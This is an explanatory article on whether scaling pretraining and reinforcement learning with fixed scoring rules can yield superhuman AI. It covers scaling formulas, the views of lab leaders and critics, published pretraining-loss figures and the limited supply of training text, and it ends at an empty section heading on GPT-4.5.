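# Scaling advocates' case that fixed-objective training is enough for superhuman AI

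## What do scaling advocates claim?

Scaling means training a larger model on more data with more compute (the amount of calculation used in training). Some researchers and company leaders hold that two existing kinds of training, scaled far enough, will produce superhuman AI, meaning AI that does a wide range of tasks better than any human can. One teaches a model to predict the next piece of text, and the other rewards it for doing well at tasks with fixed scoring rules. This opinion was unpopular in 2020, but by 2026 leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the companies with the strongest models, were publicly defending versions of it. These versions differ, and some of the writing cited for the view supports only a much weaker claim.

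### How the training works

A language model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a neural network, which is a very large collection of adjustable numbers, called weights, that turns an input into an output. For pretraining, the first stage of training, developers gather an enormous body of text and split it into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each point in the text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The penalty for each prediction is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of one half gives a penalty of 0.69, and a probability of one in a hundred gives 4.6. The loss is the average of these penalties, and training adjusts the weights in small steps to lower it.

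A scaling law is a formula, fitted to the results of many training runs, that predicts loss or performance from compute, data or model size. Gwern Branwen (2020), in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, worked through one for GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI announced in May 2020:

loss = 2.57 × C^(−0.048)

Here C is compute in petaflop/s-days, each equal to a day of calculation at 10^15 operations per second. Training GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, for which the formula gives a loss of about 1.73. A thousand times as much compute gives about 1.24. Each tenfold increase in compute therefore cuts the loss by roughly a tenth, so progress is predictable but requires ever more compute. The formula doesn't predict what a model can do at a given loss. Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist, asked what a model at the lower loss could do and answered, "I don't know."

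Reinforcement learning (RL) follows pretraining. The model attempts a task, a program or a person scores the attempt, and training adjusts the model towards the attempts that score higher. Developers call the score a verifiable reward if a program can compute it, for example by checking an answer or running tests on code. In the podcast interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (February 2026), Anthropic's chief executive said that RL scales much as pretraining does, with performance rising in step with the logarithm of training time on maths contests and many other kinds of task. The interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, had just pointed out that there was no publicly known scaling law for RL. Companies had published curves for maths contests, but for the wider range of tasks outsiders had to rely mostly on Amodei's statement.

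### What "fixed" means

Both kinds of training have a fixed objective, a goal that developers set in advance and the system does not change. "Fixed" can mean at least three things here. The dataset can be fixed, meaning one body of text collected once. The set of tasks can be fixed, meaning a closed list of exercises. The narrowest sense is a fixed scoring rule, which means that developers decide what counts as success on each task before the model starts, and the model cannot change it.

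Scaling advocates' case requires only the scoring rule to stay fixed, and their own companies keep adding data and tasks. Amodei recalls that GPT-1, OpenAI's first GPT model, learned from a narrow literary collection of about a billion words and did poorly on other kinds of text. He says models began to generalise with GPT-2, for which he and his colleagues gathered web pages that Reddit users had linked to. He thinks RL is following the same path, having moved from maths competitions to code and now to many other tasks.

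Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, gives a similar account in Alex Kantrowitz's interview *OpenAI President Greg Brockman* (2026). He says OpenAI began with maths and programming problems, which have a perfect checker, and that much of the progress since has come from learning to grade more kinds of work. A poem has no perfect checker, but another AI can mark an attempt against a rubric. This stretches the idea of a fixed rule a little, because nobody can fully inspect that AI's judgement, but it still receives the rubric before it starts marking.

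The scaling view allows developers to keep adding tasks, so it could still be right even if no frozen dataset or closed list of exercises could ever yield superhuman AI, which may well be the case. To refute it, a critic has to show that set scoring rules fall short however many of them developers add. But if people must keep thinking up new tasks, the approach also depends on human ingenuity, and "just add compute" is not quite an accurate description of it.

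### From general methods to a scaling hypothesis

Scaling advocates often appeal to *The Bitter Lesson*, an essay by Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. Sutton (2019) looks back over 70 years of AI research and finds that general methods that use more computation win in the long run, by a large margin, because computation keeps getting cheaper. Researchers plan as if they will always have today's computers, so they build in their own knowledge of the problem. This helps for a while, but eventually simpler methods running on much bigger computers overtake theirs.

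Sutton's examples are chess, Go, speech and vision. The program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive, deep search through possible moves, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode human understanding of chess. Search also succeeded in Go 20 years later, combined with learning from self-play, in which a program improves by playing against itself. In a 1970s speech recognition competition, statistical models that did far more calculation beat programs with built-in knowledge of phonemes and the human vocal tract. Deep learning later used even more computation and less built-in knowledge. Vision researchers once looked for edges and cylinders in images, but modern networks keep only a few general ideas, such as convolution (applying the same small filter across the whole picture), and perform much better. Sutton concludes that two methods, search and learning, seem to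 scale without limit.

Sutton picked his four histories for their prominence, so they illustrate a pattern more than they test it. At most, they show that general methods beat hand-built ones, not how far general methods will go. Sutton gives no date or level of ability and never mentions language models. He ends by asking for "AI agents that can discover like we can" rather than agents that contain what people have already discovered, and it is not obvious which of these a model trained on human writing would be. Sutton himself is sceptical of language models, as Patel reminded Amodei.

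Gwern's essay, a year later, makes the stronger kind of claim. The strong scaling hypothesis is that once researchers have found one scalable design for a neural network, they can simply train ever larger networks of that design, and ever more sophisticated behaviour will emerge as the easiest way to do well on all the tasks and data. Gwern compares this with biology, where the human brain looks much like a scaled-up primate brain. The immediate evidence was GPT-3. It was 117 times the size of GPT-2, and it could pick up new tasks from a few examples in its prompt, although nobody had designed it to. (Gwern also has an argument for why prediction should lead to intelligence at all, which is roughly that perfect prediction of human writing would require understanding it.)

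Gwern calls the rival position the "weak scaling hypothesis" and ascribes it to DeepMind, Google's AI lab. On that view, artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI with the full range of human mental abilities, requires researchers to invent the right algorithms piece by piece, as if rebuilding a mammal's brain one module at a time. Each module will be very large, and compute matters because it is "a more powerful tool with which to hunt for the right algorithms". The two hypotheses differ on whether AGI still requires new inventions, but both call for huge computers, so a lab's spending does not reveal which one it believes.

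The label is Gwern's interpretation of how DeepMind does research, and it was soon out of date. Gwern's *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (May 2022) lists DeepMind and Google Brain among the labs that prioritised scaling. Amodei and Ilya Sutskever were among the believers in scaling at OpenAI whom Gwern had named in 2020. Amodei left to run Anthropic, and Sutskever later changed his view.

Gwern's essay *The Scaling Hypothesis* is a bet on more than text prediction. Asked whether GPT was part of AGI, Gwern wrote, "Not the whole picture, but a big part." Gwern imagined a network 100 times the size of GPT-3, trained on video, photographs and robotics data as well as text, serving as the backbone of an RL agent that runs on thousands of tasks at once, including coding. Gwern based the agent on MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned to plan its moves in games without being given the rules. In October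 2025, Gwern added the answer "Roughly, yes" to this passage, which was written as a question about what might come next.

### The view from the companies

Amodei had written down a similar idea in 2017, in a document called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". It was not specifically about language models; at the time people were also scaling RL in games such as Go and Dota, and treating reasoning as a separate problem. As he restated it to Patel, clever new techniques matter very little and only a few things matter a lot, of which he thought he had listed seven.

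The first factor on Amodei's list is raw compute, and the second is how much data the model gets. The third is how good and how varied that data is, and here he mainly cares about breadth (GPT-1, trained on stories, is the example of data that was too narrow). The fourth is how long the training lasts. The fifth is an objective function that "can scale to the moon", meaning one that a model can keep getting better at as the training run grows. Amodei names two such objectives, the pretraining objective and the RL objective. Within RL he includes both the checkable rewards of maths and code and the more subjective ones that come from human ratings. He gave the sixth and seventh factors together, and they have to do with normalisation and conditioning, which keep training numerically stable. Signals in a large network pass through many layers of multiplication and can grow or shrink until learning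 breaks down, so engineers rescale them and keep the problem in a form that small adjustments can solve.

Amodei's list includes no particular architecture or theory of memory or reasoning. He and Sutton agree that cleverness is overrated, but Amodei adds that predicting text is one of the objectives worth scaling, a claim that does not appear in *The Bitter Lesson*. He is therefore only half right to call his hypothesis "basically the same" as Sutton's.

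Patel pressed him on the fifth factor, asking why companies pay for special RL exercises in using Slack or a web browser if models will soon learn on the job as people do. Amodei replied that the exercises provide breadth, and that models will also gain skills they weren't trained for, as they did in pretraining. He put the chance of "a country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years at 90%. Most of his remaining technical doubt was about work that is hard to check, such as planning a mission to Mars, making a discovery on the scale of CRISPR or writing a novel. He said Anthropic already saw substantial carry-over from checkable tasks to uncheckable ones, but he gave no figures.

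Brockman is blunter. He told Kantrowitz of text models, "it is going to go to AGI." OpenAI had just closed its video generator, Sora, partly because it did not have enough compute to push both the GPT models and the separate branch of technology that Sora belongs to. The GPT branch had also begun to produce results that Brockman thought decisive, including a solution, in 12 hours, to a problem that a physicist had been working on for some time. "Text" is a loose name for this branch, since the same architecture also handles speech and generates images. Asked whether OpenAI might be missing something by betting on it, Brockman said "Absolutely, yes," but added that a company has to choose.

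Later in 2026, when OpenAI launched its Astra model after its first training run on more than 100,000 GPUs, Brockman described the bet more loosely. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* (2026), he dismisses as "details" whether memory must sit in the weights and whether the system is a transformer (the network design behind GPT) "or something else". He cares about whether the whole system learns and adapts. This position is safer than his earlier one and claims less for current methods, because success with a new architecture or a new kind of memory would also support it.

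Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, disagreed with the scaling advocates in January 2026. He told Kantrowitz, in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI's Next Breakthroughs* (2026), that "one or two more big breakthroughs" may be needed before AGI, such as continual learning (a model that goes on learning after its training ends), better memory, more efficient use of context, or long-term planning. He said scaling existing ideas might be enough, but if pushed he would bet against it. He also thought known techniques had plenty of room to improve and rejected the view that large models are a dead end. He considered it an open question whether they are "a key component or the only component" of AGI.

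Hassabis and Gwern disagree about continual learning. Hassabis called it an unsolved problem, while Gwern predicted in 2022 that it would turn out to be "something that just happens naturally when training online". According to a later note on that prediction, scaling research still supports it, but nobody uses the approach in practice yet.

In January, Demis Hassabis expected AGI in five to ten years. *'It's Soon'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that by October he expected it in two to three. The earlier date does not by itself mean he has dropped his view that AGI needs breakthroughs, since breakthroughs can come sooner than expected. In April he still named continual learning, memory and reasoning as obstacles, according to 24matins' *Demis Hassabis prévoit l'arrivée de l'AGI dès 2028* (2026).

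### Who holds which claim

| | General methods win | Scale is necessary | The present recipe is sufficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sutton, 2019 | Yes, this is the thesis | Yes, in effect: breakthroughs come from scaling search and learning | Not claimed |
| Gwern, 2020 | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the recipe includes RL on thousands of tasks |
| Amodei, February 2026 | Yes | Yes | Very probably, with some doubt about tasks that are hard to check |
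| Brockman, 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes for AGI, though he leaves the architecture open |
| Hassabis, January 2026 | Yes, with an interest in hybrids of learning and search | Yes | Probably not |

Almost all of the disagreement is in the last column. Hassabis can accept all of Sutton's examples and every scaling curve Amodei cites, and still expect that something is missing. His liking for hybrids is also consistent with Sutton's view, because AlphaGo, one of the systems he mentions, combines a neural network with tree search, and those are Sutton's two methods.

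Brockman and Hassabis also define AGI differently, which explains some of the gap between their answers. Brockman's AGI can do almost any intellectual task that a person does with a computer, though it may still be uneven, and he thought OpenAI was 70–80% of the way there. Hassabis wants a system with every human cognitive ability, including the ability to invent something like general relativity, as well as physical skill. Neither definition amounts to superhuman AI, and going from AGI to superhuman AI may take more than scale. *What comes after AGI?* (Tim Genewein, 2026), an essay from Google DeepMind, describes four pathways for getting there: scaling models and data, new technological paradigms, better coordination between AI agents, and AI that improves itself.

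## Why would predicting text and earning rewards produce superhuman ability?

Scaling advocates need a separate argument for each kind of training. For pretraining, Gwern argues that a model can't predict human writing very well unless it understands what people are writing about. For reinforcement learning, the argument is that a score for right answers doesn't depend on whether any person could have found them, so it can keep rewarding improvement past the human level.

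### What it takes to predict text

In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Gwern follows an imaginary model through pretraining and measures its error in bits per character. This is like the pretraining loss, but it uses base-2 logarithms and averages over characters instead of tokens. A computer stores a plain character as one of 256 values, so a model that guesses at random needs 8 bits for each one (2^8 = 256). Once the model has learned that "e" is common, "z" is rare and a space turns up every five characters or so, it needs only about 5. Learning which words exist, and how plurals and punctuation work, brings this down to 3 or 4. By then the model spells words correctly, but its output still makes no sense.

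The model next learns which words tend to appear together. If "Jefferson" has just appeared, "Washington" is more likely to appear soon, and after a "W" the rest of the name is easy to guess. This gets the error below 3 bits. At about 2 bits, the model has learned enough grammar to write that Jefferson was president after Washington, though it sometimes reverses their order. Between 1 and 2 bits, its writing sounds human for a few sentences, but it still contradicts itself over longer passages, for example by describing someone as alive and then as dead ten sentences later.

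The mistakes that remain barely affect the average prediction error. A model that picks "he" or "she" at random for a woman called Janelle makes an error any reader would notice, yet Gwern estimates that getting every pronoun right would reduce the average by less than 0.02 bits per character. Contradictions and physical impossibilities add less than a ten-thousandth of a bit. Gwern estimates that people average about 0.7 bits, at least 0.4 better than the models of the time. (Claude Shannon's 1951 experiment, in which people guessed upcoming characters, gave a range of 0.6 to 1.3, so 0.7 is a generous estimate of human ability.) Gwern thinks this small gap contains most of what we call intelligence, such as tracking causes, following an argument, or working out what a dozen scheming dinner guests are planning. Gwern therefore concludes that "nothing less than true understanding will suffice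 for ideal prediction."

Gwern also explains why a network would learn a general rule instead of memorising examples. Memorising is easier at first, because a network can probably store tens of thousands of individual sums in the space that a method for addition would take up. But the internet contains far more arithmetic than that. A memorised table would grow too large and still fail on new sums, so training eventually favours the method. If there is too little data, or the data is too uniform, the network memorises instead.

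Even so, Gwern had never found the case for pretraining convincing, and called it "an argument admitting neither confutation nor conviction." It shows that a model with a low enough loss would have to be intelligent, but not that training could reach that loss. Theorists already had algorithms that could solve any problem on a computer bigger than the universe, and text prediction might have been just as impractical. It might have required more text than exists, impossibly large networks, or a different architecture. Or models might have kept absorbing facts without learning to reason. GPT-3 eased some of these doubts, because its loss kept falling as predicted and new skills came with it, but it couldn't show that there was enough text to reach a low enough loss.

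### What the scaling formula predicts

By Gwern's scaling formula, using a thousand times GPT-3's compute would cut the loss by 28%, from 1.73 to 1.24. The formula's exponent is −0.048, so halving the loss would take 2^(1/0.048), or about 1.9 million, times the compute.

Gwern writes that GPT-3 halved GPT-2's loss, from about 3.3 to 1.73, but this probably mixes two units. The 3.3 is in bits, because it is the base-2 logarithm of GPT-2's perplexity, which was about 10. Scaling laws normally use natural logarithms, which give the loss in nats. If the GPT-3 formula does too, GPT-2's loss should be 2.3, the natural logarithm of 10, and GPT-3 cut it by only a quarter. This correction helps Gwern's case. Gwern was asking what a further 30% drop might bring if a 50% drop had brought so much. If the earlier drop was really 25%, the next thousandfold increase in compute would be a slightly bigger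 step than the one from GPT-2 to GPT-3.

Matching Gwern's figure for human prediction, 0.7 bits per character, doesn't show that a model has reached human ability. GPT-3's loss of 1.73 nats per token is 2.5 bits, and an English token averages roughly four characters, so GPT-3 was already near 0.6 bits per character, slightly better than the human figure. The comparison is crude, because the texts were different, and Gwern thought that even a loss of 1.24 would fall short of human level. But GPT-3 certainly didn't reason as well as people do. A model can apparently match our average error by being much better at the easy parts, since its training text contains far more names, phrases and facts than anyone could remember. Gwern's claim about ideal prediction may still be true.

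### Does human text impose a human ceiling?

An obvious objection is that learning to predict text written by people can't produce more than human ability. A model lowers its loss by matching what people wrote, including their mistakes. If the typical author of a passage would get a sum wrong, the best prediction is the wrong answer. On this view, even a perfect predictor would only be a perfect imitator of people.

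Learning to predict text can give a model superhuman ability, but it doesn't ensure that the model will use it. Predicting a text can be much harder than writing it. A scientific paper may contain a measurement that took researchers a year to make, and to predict that number from the text before it, a model would have to know more than the researchers did when they started. So the loss can keep falling after the model has surpassed every individual writer. But a pretrained model continues a text as its likely author would, so if the text looks like a student's homework, the model will tend to produce a student's proof even if it could produce a better one. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) describes a similar division, in which pretraining gives a model its knowledge and later training lets the model access it.

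RL changes what counts as a good answer by rewarding correctness. A proof checker gives full marks to a correct proof that no human would have thought of, and none to a wrong one that looks exactly like a professor's. This rule doesn't refer to human performance, so it gives the human level no special place. Whether the model can exceed that level depends on how the training works.

### How rewards change a model

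DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in 2025, is the best-known openly available example. DeepSeek's method, GRPO, compares a model's attempts at the same problem. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) started from a closely related method in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. They had a model write 16 separate attempts at a maths problem, each with reasoning followed by a final answer. A program then scored the answers.

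Suppose the program gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and 2 of the 16 attempts are right. The average score is 0.125. The training software subtracts this average from each score and divides the result by the standard deviation, so each right attempt gets about +2.6 and each wrong one about −0.4. It then adjusts the weights to make the tokens in the right attempts more likely and those in the wrong attempts less likely, with a cap on how much one update can change. The updated model makes new attempts at other problems, and the cycle repeats.

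Under this arithmetic, rare successes are reinforced most strongly. If half the attempts had been right, each correct one would have earned only +1. But if all 16 fail, the model learns nothing from that problem because every attempt equals the average. So the model must be able to succeed occasionally before RL can help, which is a large part of why developers do pretraining first. It is also why researchers disagree about whether RL adds new abilities or makes existing ones more reliable.

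RL initially used little compute compared with pretraining. DeepSeek spent 100,000 GPU-hours on RL for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a version of R1 trained with RL alone after pretraining. Khatri and colleagues put that at 3.75% of the pretraining compute. They also report that OpenAI used more than ten times as much RL compute for its reasoning model o3 as for the earlier o1. Companies can't make many jumps of that size, because at about 27 times DeepSeek's share, RL uses as much compute as pretraining, and further tenfold increases would require total training compute to grow nearly as fast.

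Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours finding out what extra RL compute buys. Pretraining loss follows a power law, but their results fitted an S-shaped curve better:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R is the share of attempts that succeed on problems the researchers held back from training, and R₀ is that share at the start. C is the RL compute used so far. A is the ceiling that R approaches, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steeply R rises. If B is 1, the model has made 91% of the possible gain at ten times C_mid and 99% at a hundred times, so most of that compute adds only the last few percent of the gain.

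For their longest run, on a model with 8 billion weights, they fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours and used it to forecast the next 50,000, which it did accurately. Patel told Amodei in February 2026 that there was no public scaling law for RL, but a decent candidate had been published four months earlier, although only for models much smaller than the ones companies sell.

The ceiling is awkward for scaling advocates. Any success rate must level off by 100%, but the best recipe in these experiments levelled off at 61%. Ceilings also varied with the recipe. More precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised one from 52% to 61%, while most other popular tricks only changed how fast the model reached its ceiling. More compute wouldn't have made up for the imprecise arithmetic, so engineering still matters even if the overall design is simple.

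However, each ceiling applies to one model and one set of training problems. These runs repeatedly used the same collection of about 53,000 maths problems. A larger model had a higher ceiling, and Amodei and Brockman both expect to keep adding tasks. Amodei's remark that performance rises in step with the logarithm of training time also fits this S-curve, because its middle is nearly straight when plotted that way. A straight stretch therefore doesn't by itself show how close performance is to the ceiling.

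### What the labs' own figures show

Late in 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both published previously secret pretraining losses. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki, takes a position close to Gwern's. Pachocki thinks the many techniques of modern AI mostly harness an intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a compressor on a very large amount of data. A compressor and a predictor amount to the same thing, because a good predictor can give short codes to likely continuations and so store a text in fewer bits. Pachocki published the figures to support a proposal that developers agree not to cross limits based partly on perplexity until they can monitor AI behaviour better (Reuters, *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric*, 2026).

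*OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports a log-perplexity, or pretraining loss, of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4, and about 0.76 for a model that began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. The geometric average of the probabilities the models gave to the correct next token thus rose from 37% to 40% and then to 47%. OpenAI measures these losses on code from its own codebase that it keeps out of training, so they can't be compared with GPT-3's 1.73.

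This looks like good support for Gwern's idea that the last fractions of a bit are the valuable ones. But the models that solved open problems were also trained with RL, so we can't tell from them what the lower loss would have achieved alone. Nobody can yet predict from the loss which abilities a model will have, either. Pachocki expects more "transformative capabilities" at around 0.68 to 0.70, but adds, "I don't know what those capabilities will be". Gwern gave much the same answer in 2020. Davidmanheim (2026), *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes Pachocki's passage in full.

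Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation group METR, found that the loss on OpenAI's curve fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. The data cover only 13 models. The researcher Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape is an artefact of the measurement, but Mowshowitz (2026), who reports Ord's suspicion in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubts it.

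This doesn't really show that compute caused the improvement, because OpenAI plotted loss against date, and better data or a more efficient design would also make the curve fall. Raschka would like to see the same plot with training compute on the horizontal axis, as should anyone who wants to test the scaling hypothesis. Data and design may matter a great deal. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on Anthropic's figures, quotes the Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, each took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10^23. Those models therefore used at most about 320 times GPT-3's compute, well short of the thousandfold increase Gwern was wondering about, yet they can do far more than GPT-3 could.

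Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's pretraining loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although the products improved enormously. GPT-4.5, a larger model, was the exception. Most of the progress in that period must have come from later stages of training and from reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, makes the same point on behalf of Anthropic, where Kaplan is chief science officer. Developers measure pretraining loss before RL begins, so it can't register anything that RL adds. Kaplan set loss beside Anthropic's internal index of general capability, and oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists the results:

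| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | nearly the same for all three Claude models | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | | 140 |

GPT-4o and o1 were equally good at predicting text after pretraining, yet o1 scores 15.5 points higher. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reasonably attributes the gap to RL and the long reasoning that RL teaches. Equal loss on one company's code doesn't prove that the models were equal in every way, but a hidden difference would have to be very large to explain the gap. Better pretraining also helps. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than GPT-4o and scores 10 points higher, but it still scores below o3, so loss is a poor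 guide to scores when models have had different amounts of RL.

Anthropic's loss figures aren't directly comparable with OpenAI's. Each company tests on its own private code, and one codebase may be easier to predict than the other. They also split text into tokens differently. If two models each have a total penalty of 2 on the same word, a model that treats the word as one token has an average loss of 2, while a model that splits it into two tokens has an average of 1, even though both predict the word equally well. Davidmanheim says that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word, which would make its models look better than they are. Faisal (2026) explains in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that only the shapes of the two curves are comparable. They are similar in that the newest of three unreleased models on Anthropic's curve also has a much lower loss.

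Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, tries to measure how much progress comes from outside pretraining. The study scores open-weight reasoning models, whose weights anyone can download, on an index from the research group Epoch AI. Among models with equal pretraining perplexity, scores rose 52% as fast as they did at the open-weight frontier, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%. So perhaps half of the progress would have happened without any improvement in pretraining, though Ivanov isn't sure that the result carries over to the closed companies. The timing of recent progress is at least consistent with large gains from outside pretraining. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the top score has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024, roughly when labs turned to reasoning models and RL.

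Some of the apparent gain from reinforcement learning (RL) comes from the pretraining that preceded it. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) reports that in Khatri and colleagues' experiments, a larger pretrained model overtook an 8-billion-weight model with a sixth of the RL compute.

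## Does the limited supply of text stop scaling?

Larger models need more text, but people have written a limited amount. The data wall is the point at which more compute stops helping pretraining because useful human-made data has run out. The best-known warning about it came from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and former chief scientist of OpenAI who left in 2024 to start a rival lab, Safe Superintelligence (SSI). A year later he raised a second objection to scaling, which would apply even if text were unlimited.

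### "We have but one internet"

Sutskever gave his warning on 13 December 2024 at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. *OpenAI's Ilya Sutskever predicts major shift in AI development* (The Express Tribune, 2024) reports that he was there to accept an award for a paper he had co-written ten years earlier. "Pre-training as we know it will unquestionably end," he said. He argued that better hardware, better algorithms and larger clusters keep adding compute, while the amount of data stays the same because "we have but one internet" (CEOInterviews, *Ilya Sutskever on AI pre-training*). He called data the fossil fuel of AI and said the field had reached peak data. According to *OpenAI cofounder Ilya Sutskever says the way AI is built is about to change*, he also thought that existing data could still take AI further.

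Sutskever mentioned several possible successors: agents, which carry out tasks on their own; synthetic data, which models generate; and spending more compute while a model answers, as OpenAI's o1 does. McKay reports in *Ilya Sutskever Signals the End of Current AI Training Methods* that he also drew a comparison with biology. Brain mass rises with body mass in a regular way across mammals, but human ancestors evolved larger brains for their size than other mammals. Sutskever suggested that AI researchers might likewise find something new to scale.

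Gwern had argued nearly the opposite, that the human brain is a scaled-up primate brain. Both can be right, because a brain that simply got bigger while the body didn't would also depart from the mammal pattern. Sutskever's comparison therefore doesn't show whether human intelligence needed a new design. In the same talk, he also argued that a ten-layer network should manage anything a person can do in a tenth of a second, which assumes that an artificial neuron is equivalent to a real one. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview*, a critical commentary, finds this extremely doubtful.

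Sutskever still predicted superintelligence. *Ilya Sutskever full talk at NeurIPS 2024 Vancouver 15122024*, the notes to a recording, describes the systems he expected, which would act as agents, reason, understand and be self-aware. He thought they would also be less predictable, just as chess programs surprise grandmasters.

### From a stock of text to a limit on compute

The usual estimate of training compute is:

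compute = 6 × parameters × tokens

The parameters are the model's weights. For each token, every weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition while the model makes its prediction. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about twice as much calculation again, which brings the total to six. In 2022, DeepMind researchers found that a given amount of compute goes furthest with about 20 tokens per parameter, a result known as Chinchilla after the model they built. Substituting tokens/20 for parameters gives:

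compute = 0.3 × tokens²

So a fixed stock of text limits how much compute a developer can use efficiently. The developer can use more by training a bigger model, but the extra compute then helps less than it would with more text.

In *Will we run out of data?* (2022, later updated with figures for 2024), Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, most of them at Epoch AI, estimated the stock of text on the web from the size of Google's index. They put the index at about 250 billion web pages, with an average of 7,000 bytes of plain text per page and four bytes per token. Their median estimate is 510 trillion tokens, with a 95% interval of 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. They think only 10% to 40% of this is good enough to train on, but that repeating the good part makes it worth three to five times its size. The two adjustments nearly cancel out, leaving an effective stock of about 400 trillion tokens.

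The table compares that figure, and a rounder one of 300 trillion, with training runs of 2026.

| | Tokens | Parameters | Compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most Claude models released in 2026, at most | 18 trillion | 0.9 trillion | 10^26 |
| 100,000 GPUs for 100 days | 54 trillion | 2.7 trillion | 9 × 10^26 |
| Stock of 300 trillion tokens | 300 trillion | 15 trillion | 2.7 × 10^28 |
| Stock of 400 trillion tokens | 400 trillion | 20 trillion | 4.8 × 10^28 |

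The first row uses the limit given by Anthropic's Sam McCandlish. The second roughly represents the training run for OpenAI's Astra, which used more than 100,000 GPUs, assuming each GPU does 10^15 useful operations a second. The token and parameter counts in both rows come from the formula, so they only indicate what runs of that size would need.

On these figures, a run like Astra's could grow about 55-fold in compute before it used up the larger stock, but this would take only a sevenfold increase in text. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that the largest training datasets have grown 2.4-fold a year, a rate that would produce a sevenfold increase in a little over two years. Their own median date for using up the stock is 2028, with a range of 2026 to 2032.

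Developers may reach the limit sooner, because many train smaller models on more text than Chinchilla's 20 tokens per parameter to make them cost less to run. At 100 tokens per parameter, the formula gives a limit of about 10^28 FLOP, and Villalobos and colleagues' projection gives 6 × 10^27.

### Ways to move the limit

Repetition is the best measured of these, although the 400 trillion figure already includes it. Villalobos and colleagues rely on 2023 experiments in which Niklas Muennighoff and others found that repeating data could make up for having as much as 75% less text, so four passes through 25 trillion tokens are worth roughly as much as one pass through 100 trillion. Later passes add less and less. Based on the same experiments, the most that repetition could achieve is estimated to be the equivalent of 3 to 15 times the original text, and reaching the upper figure would take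 a very wasteful training run.

Sparse models change the calculation because they use only some of their weights for each token, and only those weights count towards compute. A model with 20 trillion weights that used a tenth of them for each token could be trained on all 400 trillion tokens with 4.8 × 10^27 FLOP, a tenth of the figure in the table. Sparsity therefore makes text run out at a lower level of compute. But it also lets developers get a bigger model for the same money, so their models may be no less capable when the text runs out.

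Images and video would extend the supply of data only briefly. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that the web's images are equivalent to 300 trillion tokens and its video to 1,350 trillion. Even if each of these tokens were as useful as a token of good text, the total would be about five times the text stock, which is less than two years of growth. Private posts and messages might add about a year and a half, but using them would be a serious breach of privacy, and they are split among rival companies. Villalobos and colleagues also estimate the cost of hiring people to write. Ten million people typing eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words a year, for hundreds of billions of dollars in wages.

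Models can write far more cheaply than that. OpenAI's were reportedly producing 100 billion words a day in 2024, or about 36 trillion a year. But if researchers repeatedly train models on the output of earlier models, the text becomes more uniform and less realistic, although mixing in human writing reduces the problem. Generated data works much better where a program can check it. AlphaGeometry, a DeepMind system from 2024, learned entirely from computer-generated geometry problems and proofs. Every proof was correct because a logic engine had derived it. The system solved 25 of 30 olympiad problems, while the best earlier program had solved 10. Nobody has a similar engine for history essays, so we can infer little from this result about generated text in general.

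Training on checked synthetic data is also similar to reinforcement learning (RL), which needs a supply of tasks more than text. Running out of text would therefore stop only pretraining, one of the two kinds of training that scaling advocates rely on.

Villalobos and colleagues themselves think developers will probably get past the shortage by using synthetic data, transfer from other kinds of data and more efficient training. They cite a 2023 interview in which Amodei put the chance that a lack of data would halt scaling at 10%. An older post, *Will scaling work?*, was far too pessimistic about what AI could do with the data available. It extrapolated from scaling laws and estimated that advocates would need 100,000 times more data than they had, a gap that repetition and images can't fill. AI went on to solve famous open problems in mathematics in 2026, and it can't have done so by reading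 100,000 times more text, because that much text doesn't exist. The post's estimate may still hold for pretraining alone.

### GPT-4.5 and the turn to RL

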